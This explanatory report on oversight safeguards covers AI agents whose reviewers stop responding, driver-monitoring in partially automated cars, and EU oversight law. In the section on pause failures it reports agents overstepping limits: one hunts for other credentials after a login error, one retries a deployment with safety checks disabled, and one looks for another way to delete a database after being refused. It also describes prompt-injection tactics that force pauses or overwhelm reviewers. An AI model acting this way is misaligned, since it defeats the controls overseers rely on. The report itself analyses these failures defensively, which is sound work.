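Planting errors regularly might improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it, because people detect rare signals less well than common ones, as the vigilance experiments showed. This effect would be worth testing.

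### Four rules for silence

Planted errors only help when the reviewer answers, so the system also needs a fallback for when no answer comes. Four fallbacks are reasonable for agents.

| Rule | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delay costs little and the work can stop cleanly | The job never finishes, or the request goes out of date |
| Refuse the action | The rest of the task can go on without it | The agent reaches the same result by another route |
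| Continue within limits agreed beforehand | The reviewer foresaw the situation and the action is reversible | The limits allow something nobody intended |
| Ask another reviewer | The decision is urgent and somebody else knows the work | The other person approves without understanding it |

Waiting for the user is the safest default, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every command. This probably explains much of the enthusiasm for switching the prompts off.

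Refusing an action lets the agent carry on with something else. For example, when Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the process if it can't ask anyone.

The limit of 20 refusals may cause needless stops on long jobs. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. At that rate, an agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions overnight will get 20 refusals on average, and may stop hours before the user returns in the morning. A limit on the rate of refusals would suit long jobs better than a limit on their number.

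An agent that continues within agreed limits resembles an insulin pump delivering preset doses. The limits need to be specific enough for a program to check, such as "copy up to 40,000 records into the new database before 6 p.m., and change nothing in the old one." An instruction like "carry on with the migration" could cover almost anything.

Asking another reviewer helps only if that person has the time and knowledge to decide. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers have expertise in the work and gain nothing from approving it. The second reviewer may also have a queue, as San Francisco's remote taxi operators did during the power cut.

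The table omits treating silence as approval because this is almost never justified. The reviewer's silence does not make an action safer, and if an action is harmless enough to go ahead without an answer, the reviewer can approve it in advance so that the agent need not ask.

One agent can use all four rules at once. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents should prefer reversible actions when they are uncertain and need a stronger justification for irreversible ones. The rule an agent follows when its reviewer is silent should therefore depend on the action it is about to take, as well as on how long the reviewer has been silent.

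### An agent moving customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. At 9:00 the reviewer reads the plan and agrees to some limits. The agent may copy records and compare the copies with the originals without asking. It must get approval before taking any other action, and it must stop if a question goes unanswered for two hours.

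The agent copies 500 records every four minutes. At 11:02 it finds 40 pairs of records that may each describe the same customer and asks whether to merge them. Nobody answers. After 15 minutes it sends a message to the reviewer's phone, and after an hour it tries to reach a named colleague, who is on a flight.

| Step | While nobody answers | Where it can stop cleanly | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
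| Copy records | Continue for up to two hours | After any batch of 500 | Cancel the unfinished batch |
| Compare copies with originals | Continue for up to two hours | At any time | Nothing to undo |
| Merge possible duplicates | Wait | Before each merge | Restore both originals from saved copies |
| Switch the website to the new database | Wait | Before the switch | Switch back, then transfer any orders placed since |
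| Email customers about the change | Wait | Before the first email | Impossible |
| Delete the old records | Wait | Before deleting anything | Restore a backup, if there is one |

The agent does not need to stop copying while it waits for a decision about merging. It can copy both records in each pair and add them to a list, so that whoever comes back can decide whether to merge them.

At 13:02 the two hours run out. The agent has copied 60 batches, or 30,000 records, and is halfway through the next. Databases can treat a group of changes as a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If each batch is a transaction, the agent can cancel the unfinished one without leaving it half copied. It should not undo the 60 finished batches. They do no harm, because the website still uses the old database, and deleting 30,000 records would be a large new action that nobody has approved.

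The agent should then give up its access to both databases, so that neither it nor anybody who hijacks it can change them during the pause. It also needs to leave a report that a person can take in quickly:

- It has copied and checked 30,000 of the 40,000 records. The old database is unchanged and still in use.
- It cancelled one unfinished batch.
- It needs a decision on 40 possible duplicates, which it has left separate.
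- It has not switched the website, emailed anyone or deleted anything.
- It tried the reviewer at 11:02 and 11:17 and the colleague at 12:02.

The longer the pause lasts, the more of the copied records go out of date. If 1 percent of customers change their details each day, about 300 records will be out of date by the next day, and the agent must copy those again before anyone switches the website over. The agent should mention this in its report too, or the reviewer may come back after a long weekend and approve the switch based on an outdated comparison.

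Losing the reviewer just after the switch would be much worse, because customers would already be placing orders in the new database, and stopping or switching back would both carry some risk. Before switching, the agent should confirm that the reviewer will be available for the next hour and agree with them on what it will do if they are not, such as switching back if more than 2 percent of logins fail. A quick "yes" when asked about availability is weak evidence of attention, so it would be better to ask the reviewer to choose the failure limit.

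### How the pause itself goes wrong

The transaction in the example worked because all the changes were in one database. Many tasks involve several systems whose changes cannot be undone together. An agent that books a trip may pay for the flight and then stop before it reserves the hotel. For tasks like this, the designer has to decide in advance which step commits the user, and have the agent get approval for all the related steps before it takes that one. Saving the agent's progress also helps, since an agent that loses track of what it has done during a pause may pay for the flight again.

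An agent or an automatic check can treat a user's consent as covering more than the user intended. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Approving one action also does not mean approving the next similar one. Approval prompts can limit these errors by stating exactly what the approval covers and when it expires.

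The reviewer's return is also risky, because a reviewer who clears 60 waiting prompts in two minutes spends only two seconds on each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. This works well for 60 edits to one program, but the reviewer could miss an irreversible action, such as an email to every customer, among minor edits. Irreversible actions therefore need their own prompts, at the top. The agent should also drop requests that are no longer relevant.

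Outsiders may be able to cause pauses through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the agent in text that it will read, such as a web page or the notes field of a customer record. Even when a safeguard blocks the attack, three blocked actions in a row may stop the whole job. An attacker who wanted to delay the migration would therefore need only a few records with suspicious notes. An attacker who wanted a bad action approved could first overwhelm the reviewer with harmless questions. Setting the suspicious records aside and continuing with the rest would help, as would limiting how many questions text from any one source can trigger.

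The most serious failure is an agent that does not treat a refusal as a reason to stop. In a Next Web article on Amazon's doubts about human approval, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gives the example of an agent told to upgrade a database. The agent can fixate on deleting and recreating the database, and if it learns that it has no permission to delete, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic's incident log includes one agent that searched for other credentials after a login error and another that retried a failed deployment with the safety check turned off. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

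Brandwine said that explaining why an action is forbidden, for instance because it would disrupt a live service, gave much better results than a bare refusal. Explanations are worth giving, but they still rely on the agent to cooperate. Foster recommends enforcing important limits outside the model, in a small trusted program that the agent cannot change. When the reviewer stops responding, that program would withdraw the agent's passwords and network access, and the agent could not override the pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar check for the company's test environments. If a model aggressively probes the environment or tries to escape it, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

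### Should people review agents at all?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies have told users to supervise agents without giving them the means to do it, and that supervising with poor tools erodes the skills that supervision requires, an AI version of Bainbridge's ironies of automation. Their proposals for improving human review include asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, scheduling breaks, rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. They argue that better explanations and logs would not be enough, because tired people do not read them.

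The programming study provides some evidence for these remedies. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They targeted their checks better and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Nobody has yet tested all the remedies together on people who review agents every day. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

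Brandwine would replace most routine review with automatic limits. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he says that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." Amazon instead uses fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Each agent has its own identity in the logs, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. Brandwine would still use human review, but "judiciously, where you absolutely need it."

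Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told a conference audience that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step has only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. The exact figure is 37 percent if errors are independent and a single one spoils the job. A reviewer who caught 13.6 percent of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, would raise the chance only to 42 percent, and would need almost three hours at ten seconds per step. A check that caught 89 percent would raise it to 90 percent. These figures illustrate how much the catch rate matters but are not a forecast, because ordinary mistakes may be much harder to catch than dangerous commands.

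Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, a service launched in December 2026 that translates a company's rules into logic and proves whether an agent's actions comply with them. Fatigue does not affect these proofs, but Greenlight drafts rules from a company's documents and its agents' past behavior, and it will enforce an outdated rule as strictly as a good one. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident that cost Amazon orders and involved advice an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon responded by adding reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI.

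Combining the two approaches sounds like an easy compromise, but it depends on how they are combined. Anthropic's experiment recorded what the tester and the automatic check each did with the same command, and its published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the automatic check stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, against 937 for the check alone. Adding human approval to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, while requiring a prompt for every action. The testers caught only 5 percent of the commands that got past the check, a smaller share than they caught overall, so the two safeguards were far from independent.

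People add more when they do a different job from the automated checks. They seem to engage with plans, and they can notice that a rule is out of date or that a task is a bad idea, which checks on single commands aren't built to do. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, also make it hard to remove people altogether.

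If the reviewer had to approve every batch of customer records, they would get 80 prompts, nearly all for harmless copying, before the one about deleting the old database. With automatic limits on the copying, the reviewer has five decisions to make after approving the plan: the duplicates, the switch, the failure limit, the email and the deletion. A company can reasonably expect someone to read five prompts properly, and it can let the agent wait until they do.

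## Testing whether the safeguard makes the whole system safer

A safeguard can pass every laboratory test and still leave the roads no safer, because people may respond to it by using the automation more. To find out, a designer needs to compare driving with no automation, with automation but no safeguard, and with both. Comparing the last two shows whether the safeguard works, but the designer needs the first to learn whether people would be better off driving themselves.

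### How safer miles can add up to more crashes

Suppose drivers cover 1,000 million motorway miles a year and have one crash per million miles when they drive manually. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| | Miles on automation | Crashes per million automated miles | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| Automation without the safeguard | 200 million | 1.5 | 1,100 |
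| Automation with the safeguard | 600 million | 1.2 | 1,120 |

In this example, the safeguard makes each automated mile 20 percent safer, but the total number of crashes rises by 20 because drivers trust the system more and use it three times as much. If they had kept their use below 500 million miles, the safeguard would have reduced the total. Even with the safeguard, an automated mile is riskier than a manual one, so any use of the automation adds crashes.

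Where people use the automation matters too. Suppose that, with the safeguard, it has 0.9 crashes per million miles in clear weather, against 1 for manual driving, but 4 in heavy rain, against 2. Using it for 300 million clear miles prevents 30 crashes. Using it for just 20 million miles in heavy rain causes 40. A designer therefore has to work out the change separately for each kind of road and weather, and then add up the results:

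extra crashes = automated miles × (automated crash rate − manual crash rate)

### What the IIHS ratings test

The best-known public test of these safeguards scores how a car behaves and does not measure crashes. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) gives penalty points for falling short in each of seven categories.

| Category | What earns a "good" rating | Points for a "poor" rating |
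|---|---|---|
| Safety features | The automation works only with seat belts, automatic braking and lane-departure protection on | 50 |
| Driver monitoring | The car notices lowered eyes, a lowered head and hands off the wheel within 15 seconds | 30 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or an emergency slowdown within 20 | 30 |
| Emergency procedures | The car starts slowing within 35 seconds, calls for help and locks the driver out for the rest of the drive | 30 |
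| Cooperative steering | Lane centring stays on while the driver steers | 10 |
| Restarting after a stop | The car does not set off by itself after a long stop or while the driver is looking away | 5 |
| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms every one | 5 |

A total of 9 or less is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and anything higher poor. The testers try to fool the car by covering the camera with foil, draping cheesecloth over the driver's face, strapping an ankle weight to the steering wheel and giving the driver a foam block the size of a phone to hold.

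IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The best, Lexus Teammate, sounded an alert 4 seconds after the driver looked away and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action. In January 2026, IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* page still listed only these 14 systems, in cars from model years 2021 to 2024. The two Tesla systems ran software that predated the December 2023 recall.

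The total score can hide a serious weakness. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet all the emergency requirements, but it rated poor for driver monitoring, and even an excellent emergency stop is of little use if the car does not detect that one is needed. By the published weights, Super Cruise had 46 points, which made it marginal overall.

Ford's BlueCruise earned an acceptable rating for driver monitoring from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which no other company's system matched, and a good rating for attention reminders. Most of its 73 points came from the safety-features category. Yet in both fatal BlueCruise crashes, the monitor classed the driver as attentive in the final seconds. The IIHS tests would not have revealed either failure, because they do not include repeated short glances or a phone held up in front of the windscreen. IIHS also tests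 only in daylight and good weather, on flat, straight roads, whereas both crashes happened at night.

IIHS runs most tests three times and uses the worst result. This is stricter than averaging them, but a system that fails 30 percent of the time would still pass all three runs about a third of the time.

Carmakers also have little to lose from a poor rating. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) shows that the requirements for the institute's main safety awards do not include the rating, so a car with a poor attention safeguard can still win the top award.

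### What Euro NCAP adds

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol covers driving with and without automation. The November 2024 draft, to which Euro NCAP expected only minor changes, awards up to 30 points for driver engagement, 25 of them for monitoring. Up to 15 of those 25 are for detecting distraction and up to 10 are for detecting drowsiness, intoxication, sleep and unresponsive drivers.

It is much stricter than IIHS about which drivers the monitor must work for. The monitor must work for drivers from their teens to age 80, with any skin tone and eye openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, in light from bright sun to near darkness. If dark sunglasses or a hat stop it from working, the car must tell the driver within 10 seconds.

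A car earns only half the points for detecting phone use if all it does is warn the driver. To earn the rest, it must make its collision systems more sensitive while the driver is distracted, for example by warning of a crash at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 6 metres in that time. This is a good way to use an imperfect monitor because the driver won't notice the adjustment unless there is a hazard, so a mistaken reading is much less annoying than a needless chime.

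The protocol also has gaps. Manufacturers supply most of the evidence in a dossier, and a laboratory spot-checks some of the situations. The draft sets minimum detection rates but deals with false alarms through a separate assessment of whether drivers find the system acceptable. Its phone tests exclude a phone held in the central part of the driver's view through the windscreen, where a monitor is most likely to mistake looking at the phone for looking at the road. Stopping the car for an unresponsive driver earns only 2 of the 30 points.

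Neither programme tests how drivers behave after months with the system, or whether a good score goes with fewer crashes.

### Crash and insurance evidence on partial automation

The most careful crash study so far found no convincing benefit from partial automation. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police reports from 17 US states to compare Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. She compared rates of the types of crash that partial automation might prevent, first on motorways, where people mostly use it, and then on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where they rarely do. The table gives the difference in crash rates, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

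| Cars and type of crash | Motorways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, hitting the car in front | 26% lower (0 to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20 to 59% lower) |
| Nissan Rogue, leaving the lane | 25% lower (0 to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7 to 49% lower) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The last column casts doubt on the Nissan's promising motorway results. The system is seldom used on slow roads, so it cannot have prevented that many crashes there, and something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, since the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark and IIHS (2024) reported that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights.

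Insurance claims give similar results. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, found that Rogues with emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that adding partial automation made no further difference. BMWs with adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer such claims, compared with 13 percent fewer for those with emergency braking alone. But Cicchino found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a more capable emergency braking system, so the cruise control may not have caused any of the extra reduction. Insurance data also include many bumps in car parks, which would hide a benefit on motorways.

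These results don't rule out an effect from partial automation. Neither Cicchino nor HLDI knew whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and many owners hardly use it. In one study that Cicchino cites, drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for between 8 and 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If the BMW drivers used theirs for 15 percent, halving the risk of a crash while it was on would lower their overall crash rate by only 7.5 percent, and doubling the risk would raise the rate by 15 percent. Both figures fall within the BMW confidence interval, so the study cannot rule out either effect.

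*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), which GM paid for and helped write, did use records of when the system was on, but it identified only eight relevant crashes on roads where Super Cruise works. The system had been on around the time of one of them. Drivers used it for about 18 percent of their miles on those roads, so one or two of the eight crashes would be expected to happen with it on if it made no difference. Even if it doubled the risk, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing no more than one such crash. Leslie and colleagues rightly say that their result does not establish that there is no effect.

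Research on automatic emergency braking is an example of good evidence. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transport research institute, matched records of about 12 million GM vehicles to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. Emergency braking led to 57 percent fewer injury crashes in which the car hit the one in front, and lane-keeping assistance led to 14 percent fewer injury crashes in which a single car left the road. These features are easier to study because most people leave them on. The cars and systems in Cicchino's study are also ageing, but newer data do not seem to have changed IIHS's view. In June 2026 its head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology", according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*.

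### Evidence on driver monitoring

Driver monitoring might help even if partial automation doesn't, since people also get distracted when they drive manually. The evidence is more limited, and most of it is about what drivers do and think, not whether they crash less.

Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with a camera that monitors the driver whether or not automation is on. Although 97 percent of users had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, 87 percent of owners drove with the system on for all or most trips. This should reassure designers who worry that drivers will switch a monitor off. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports that most owners believed the system made them safer drivers. That belief is weak evidence of safety, because drivers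 are poor at noticing their own lapses, especially those the camera also missed.

Data from cars on the road show that drivers respond to reminders. LeBlanc's *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* found that drivers received at least one attention reminder on 49 percent of the occasions they used Super Cruise, and that 90 percent of the reminders ended without a stronger alert. Drivers may have gone back to watching the road, or they may have learned to look up just long enough to end the reminder, as drivers in the one-month Autopilot study learned to satisfy the wheel sensor.

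An insurance study comes closer to measuring crashes but cannot isolate the effect of driver monitoring. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes an analysis of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 in which claims fell as cars gained more safety features. The most advanced bundle included a driver attention alert, but any of its other features, such as pedestrian detection and adaptive cruise control, could account for the fall.

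The crash studies compare cars with automation to cars without it, but none compares the same automation with and without a safeguard. Tesla's 2023 recall could have allowed that comparison, but the company's data are confidential.

### Why missing crash data matters

US police reports and insurance claims usually do not record whether partial automation was on. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve it, but companies can report only the crashes they know about. Suppose two companies' systems each have 100 crashes in the same number of miles. If one company's cars automatically report 90 of them and the other company hears about only 30, the second system appears three times as safe. A regulator that compares the reported crashes will put pressure on the company with the better data.

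The NTSB asked NHTSA in April 2026 to require cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of these crashes. It also wants the cars to record whether the system was on, what alerts it gave and whether anything had failed. Without a record of alerts, nobody can tell whether a driver ignored a warning or never got one, and the safeguard would need different changes in each case.

Crash counts also mean little without the number of miles driven. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles people drive with these systems on. The NTSB has now closed that request, recording NHTSA's response as unacceptable, and its replacement recommendations do not mention mileage.

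Even a per-mile crash rate has to be compared with the rate for similar driving. According to Cicchino, interstate highways carried 26 percent of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10 percent of crashes. If people used a system only on interstates, it would therefore seem to have 62 percent fewer crashes per mile than average driving, even if it had no effect. Cicchino cites work by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for motorway driving and found a much smaller advantage for Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

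Even a billion miles of driving may be too few to show whether a system reduces deaths. GM announced in April 2026 that customers had driven that distance hands-free with Super Cruise. Suppose that ordinary driving on the same roads causes six deaths per billion miles. If there were three deaths with Super Cruise, the system might have halved the risk, but even if it had no effect, there would be three or fewer deaths about 15 percent of the time. Less serious crashes are common enough to give a clearer answer, but they are also the most likely to go unreported.

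### Does a camera justify hands-free driving?

The case for hands-free driving starts from a weakness in the older rules. The UN steering regulation only required a car to check that the driver was holding the wheel, and the system could stay on for a minute without hands on it, which is two kilometres at 120 km/h. The Tesla crashes into emergency vehicles showed that a hand on the wheel does not prove attention, so regulators have allowed drivers to let go on motorways if a camera watches their eyes.

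ETSC welcomes the cameras but doubts that they are enough. It cites research in which experienced users of assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually. It also says that cameras may not work equally well for everyone and that drivers can trick them. ETSC wanted the 5-second limit in the original UN Regulation 171 cut to 3.5 seconds, or preferably 2, but the later hands-free rules set a 3.5-second limit only at the highest speed they allow.

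Manufacturers mostly argue from convenience and experience. After the IIHS ratings came out, GM told Claims Journal that Super Cruise "is meant to serve as an enhancement to the driving experience" and did not call it a safety feature. When GM announced the billion miles, it presented Super Cruise as the basis for cars that will let drivers look away from the road, starting in 2028. LeBlanc's data offer some support for a safety benefit, since cars braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than under manual driving or adaptive cruise control. But drivers choose when to switch it on and may choose easier stretches of road.

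Both sides tend to make the wrong comparison. To justify hands-off driving, a carmaker would have to show that it is as safe as hands-on driving with the same camera. Hands-off driving with a camera may well be safer than hands-on driving with only a wheel sensor, but that supports adding the camera, not letting go of the wheel. The distraction studies that ETSC cites don't settle the question, because many of the drivers in them used systems with weak monitoring. Until someone makes the right comparison, ETSC has the stronger argument, since keeping a hand on the wheel is little trouble for the driver and saves time in an emergency.

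### What the law requires of cars

Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has had to warn a distracted driver, whether or not it has any automation. The rule also covers trucks and buses, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* (Larkin, 2026). The warning must come after the driver has looked away for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in 6 seconds. ETSC calls the 6-second limit senseless because children and cyclists are most likely to be near roads where cars drive at these lower speeds.

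The mandate requires only a warning, and the car need not slow down if the driver ignores it. ETSC says that a system can comply by detecting only long looks towards the lap or feet, although many drivers hold or mount their phones at dashboard height. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* describes systems that also watch for looks at the instruments and the centre screen, so some carmakers may be going beyond the minimum. It also reports complaints that the systems mistake ordinary blinking for drowsiness. Carscoops says driver monitoring is expected to save 25,000 lives by 2038, but the European Commission made that estimate for the whole package of vehicle safety rules.

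European cars with partial automation must also meet the UN rules on escalating warnings and emergency stops. Those rules do not apply in the United States, which has no federal performance standard for monitoring drivers who use partial automation. A US carmaker can sell such a system with a camera, a wheel sensor or no monitor. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but by then people have usually been hurt. Carscoops expects driver monitoring to be compulsory in new American cars by 2027, but in April 2026 the NTSB was still asking NHTSA to require it. The NTSB was also asking the Department of Transportation for guidelines on basic matters such as how fast these systems should be allowed to go.

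### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans, to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Most coding agents are not high-risk under the Act, and cars, trains and aircraft come under their own safety laws.

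These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed amendments that delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require anyone to check that the overseer is paying attention. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates. A company could appoint a well-trained reviewer who approves every recommendation in two seconds and still appear to comply. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective", and the approval times would be good evidence if the company had kept them. When a system identifies people remotely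 from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. This helps if one is careless, but the law does not require evidence that either looked closely.

### A test plan for designers

Neither the ratings nor the law establishes whether a safeguard works in daily use, so designers have to test that themselves. The table lists six things to measure and, for each, an easy way to get a misleadingly good result.

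| What to measure | How to measure it | What would make the result look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Missed lapses | Have independent reviewers label random stretches of video from separate cameras | Reviewing only the moments around alarms |
| False alarms | Count them per hour, separately for different faces, glasses and lighting | Reporting only the average |
| Response after each stage | Record where people look, how soon they act and what they do in the next 30 seconds | Counting any touch of the wheel as a response |
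| Harm from fallbacks | Count needless activations on the road, and test every fallback in simulated traffic | Testing only on an empty track |
| Behaviour after months | Follow the same people for at least six months, and record how much and where they use the automation | Stopping after the first few weeks |
| Unresponsive overseers | Run unannounced drills | Telling everybody involved when the drill will happen |

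Three successful runs are too few for anything that has to work in an emergency. To be 95 percent confident that an emergency stop fails less than 1 percent of the time, a designer needs 299 successful runs in a row. Most of these runs can take place in simulation, as long as enough track tests confirm that the simulator behaves like the car.

Software updates rarely reach every car on the same day, so a carmaker can run a crash trial by choosing at random which cars get a new safeguard first and comparing them with the others until those get it too. With the invented rates from the start of this section, 1.5 crashes per million automated miles without the safeguard and 1.2 with it, each group would need about 240 million automated miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each driver covers 5,000 automated miles a year, that means about 48,000 cars in each group for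 a year, which a large carmaker could manage.

Comparing automation with no automation is much harder. A carmaker could offer a free trial to randomly chosen owners and count every crash in both groups, whether or not the automation was on, so that the total includes the effect of heavier use. But if owners used the automation for 20 percent of their miles and those miles were 20 percent riskier, total crashes would rise by only 4 percent. Detecting that rise would take about 10,000 crashes in each group, or roughly 10 billion motorway miles. No single company is likely to have that much data soon, so regulators have good reason to collect crash and mileage data from all of them in the same format.

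Drills need the least data and can expose the worst failures. In a car on a closed track, with a second person ready to take over, the test driver should simulate collapsing in several ways: slumped against the wheel, upright with open eyes, or with a foot resting on the accelerator. Investigators of the Waterfall train crash learned only afterwards that an unconscious driver's legs could hold down the deadman pedal. For an AI agent, the reviewer can stop answering halfway through a job in a test environment while the designer checks that the agent stops cleanly, loses its access and contacts somebody else. For a fleet of driverless taxis, half the remote operators can log off during a simulated power cut. If the fallback includes a call for help, the drill should continue until somebody answers and can say where the car is.
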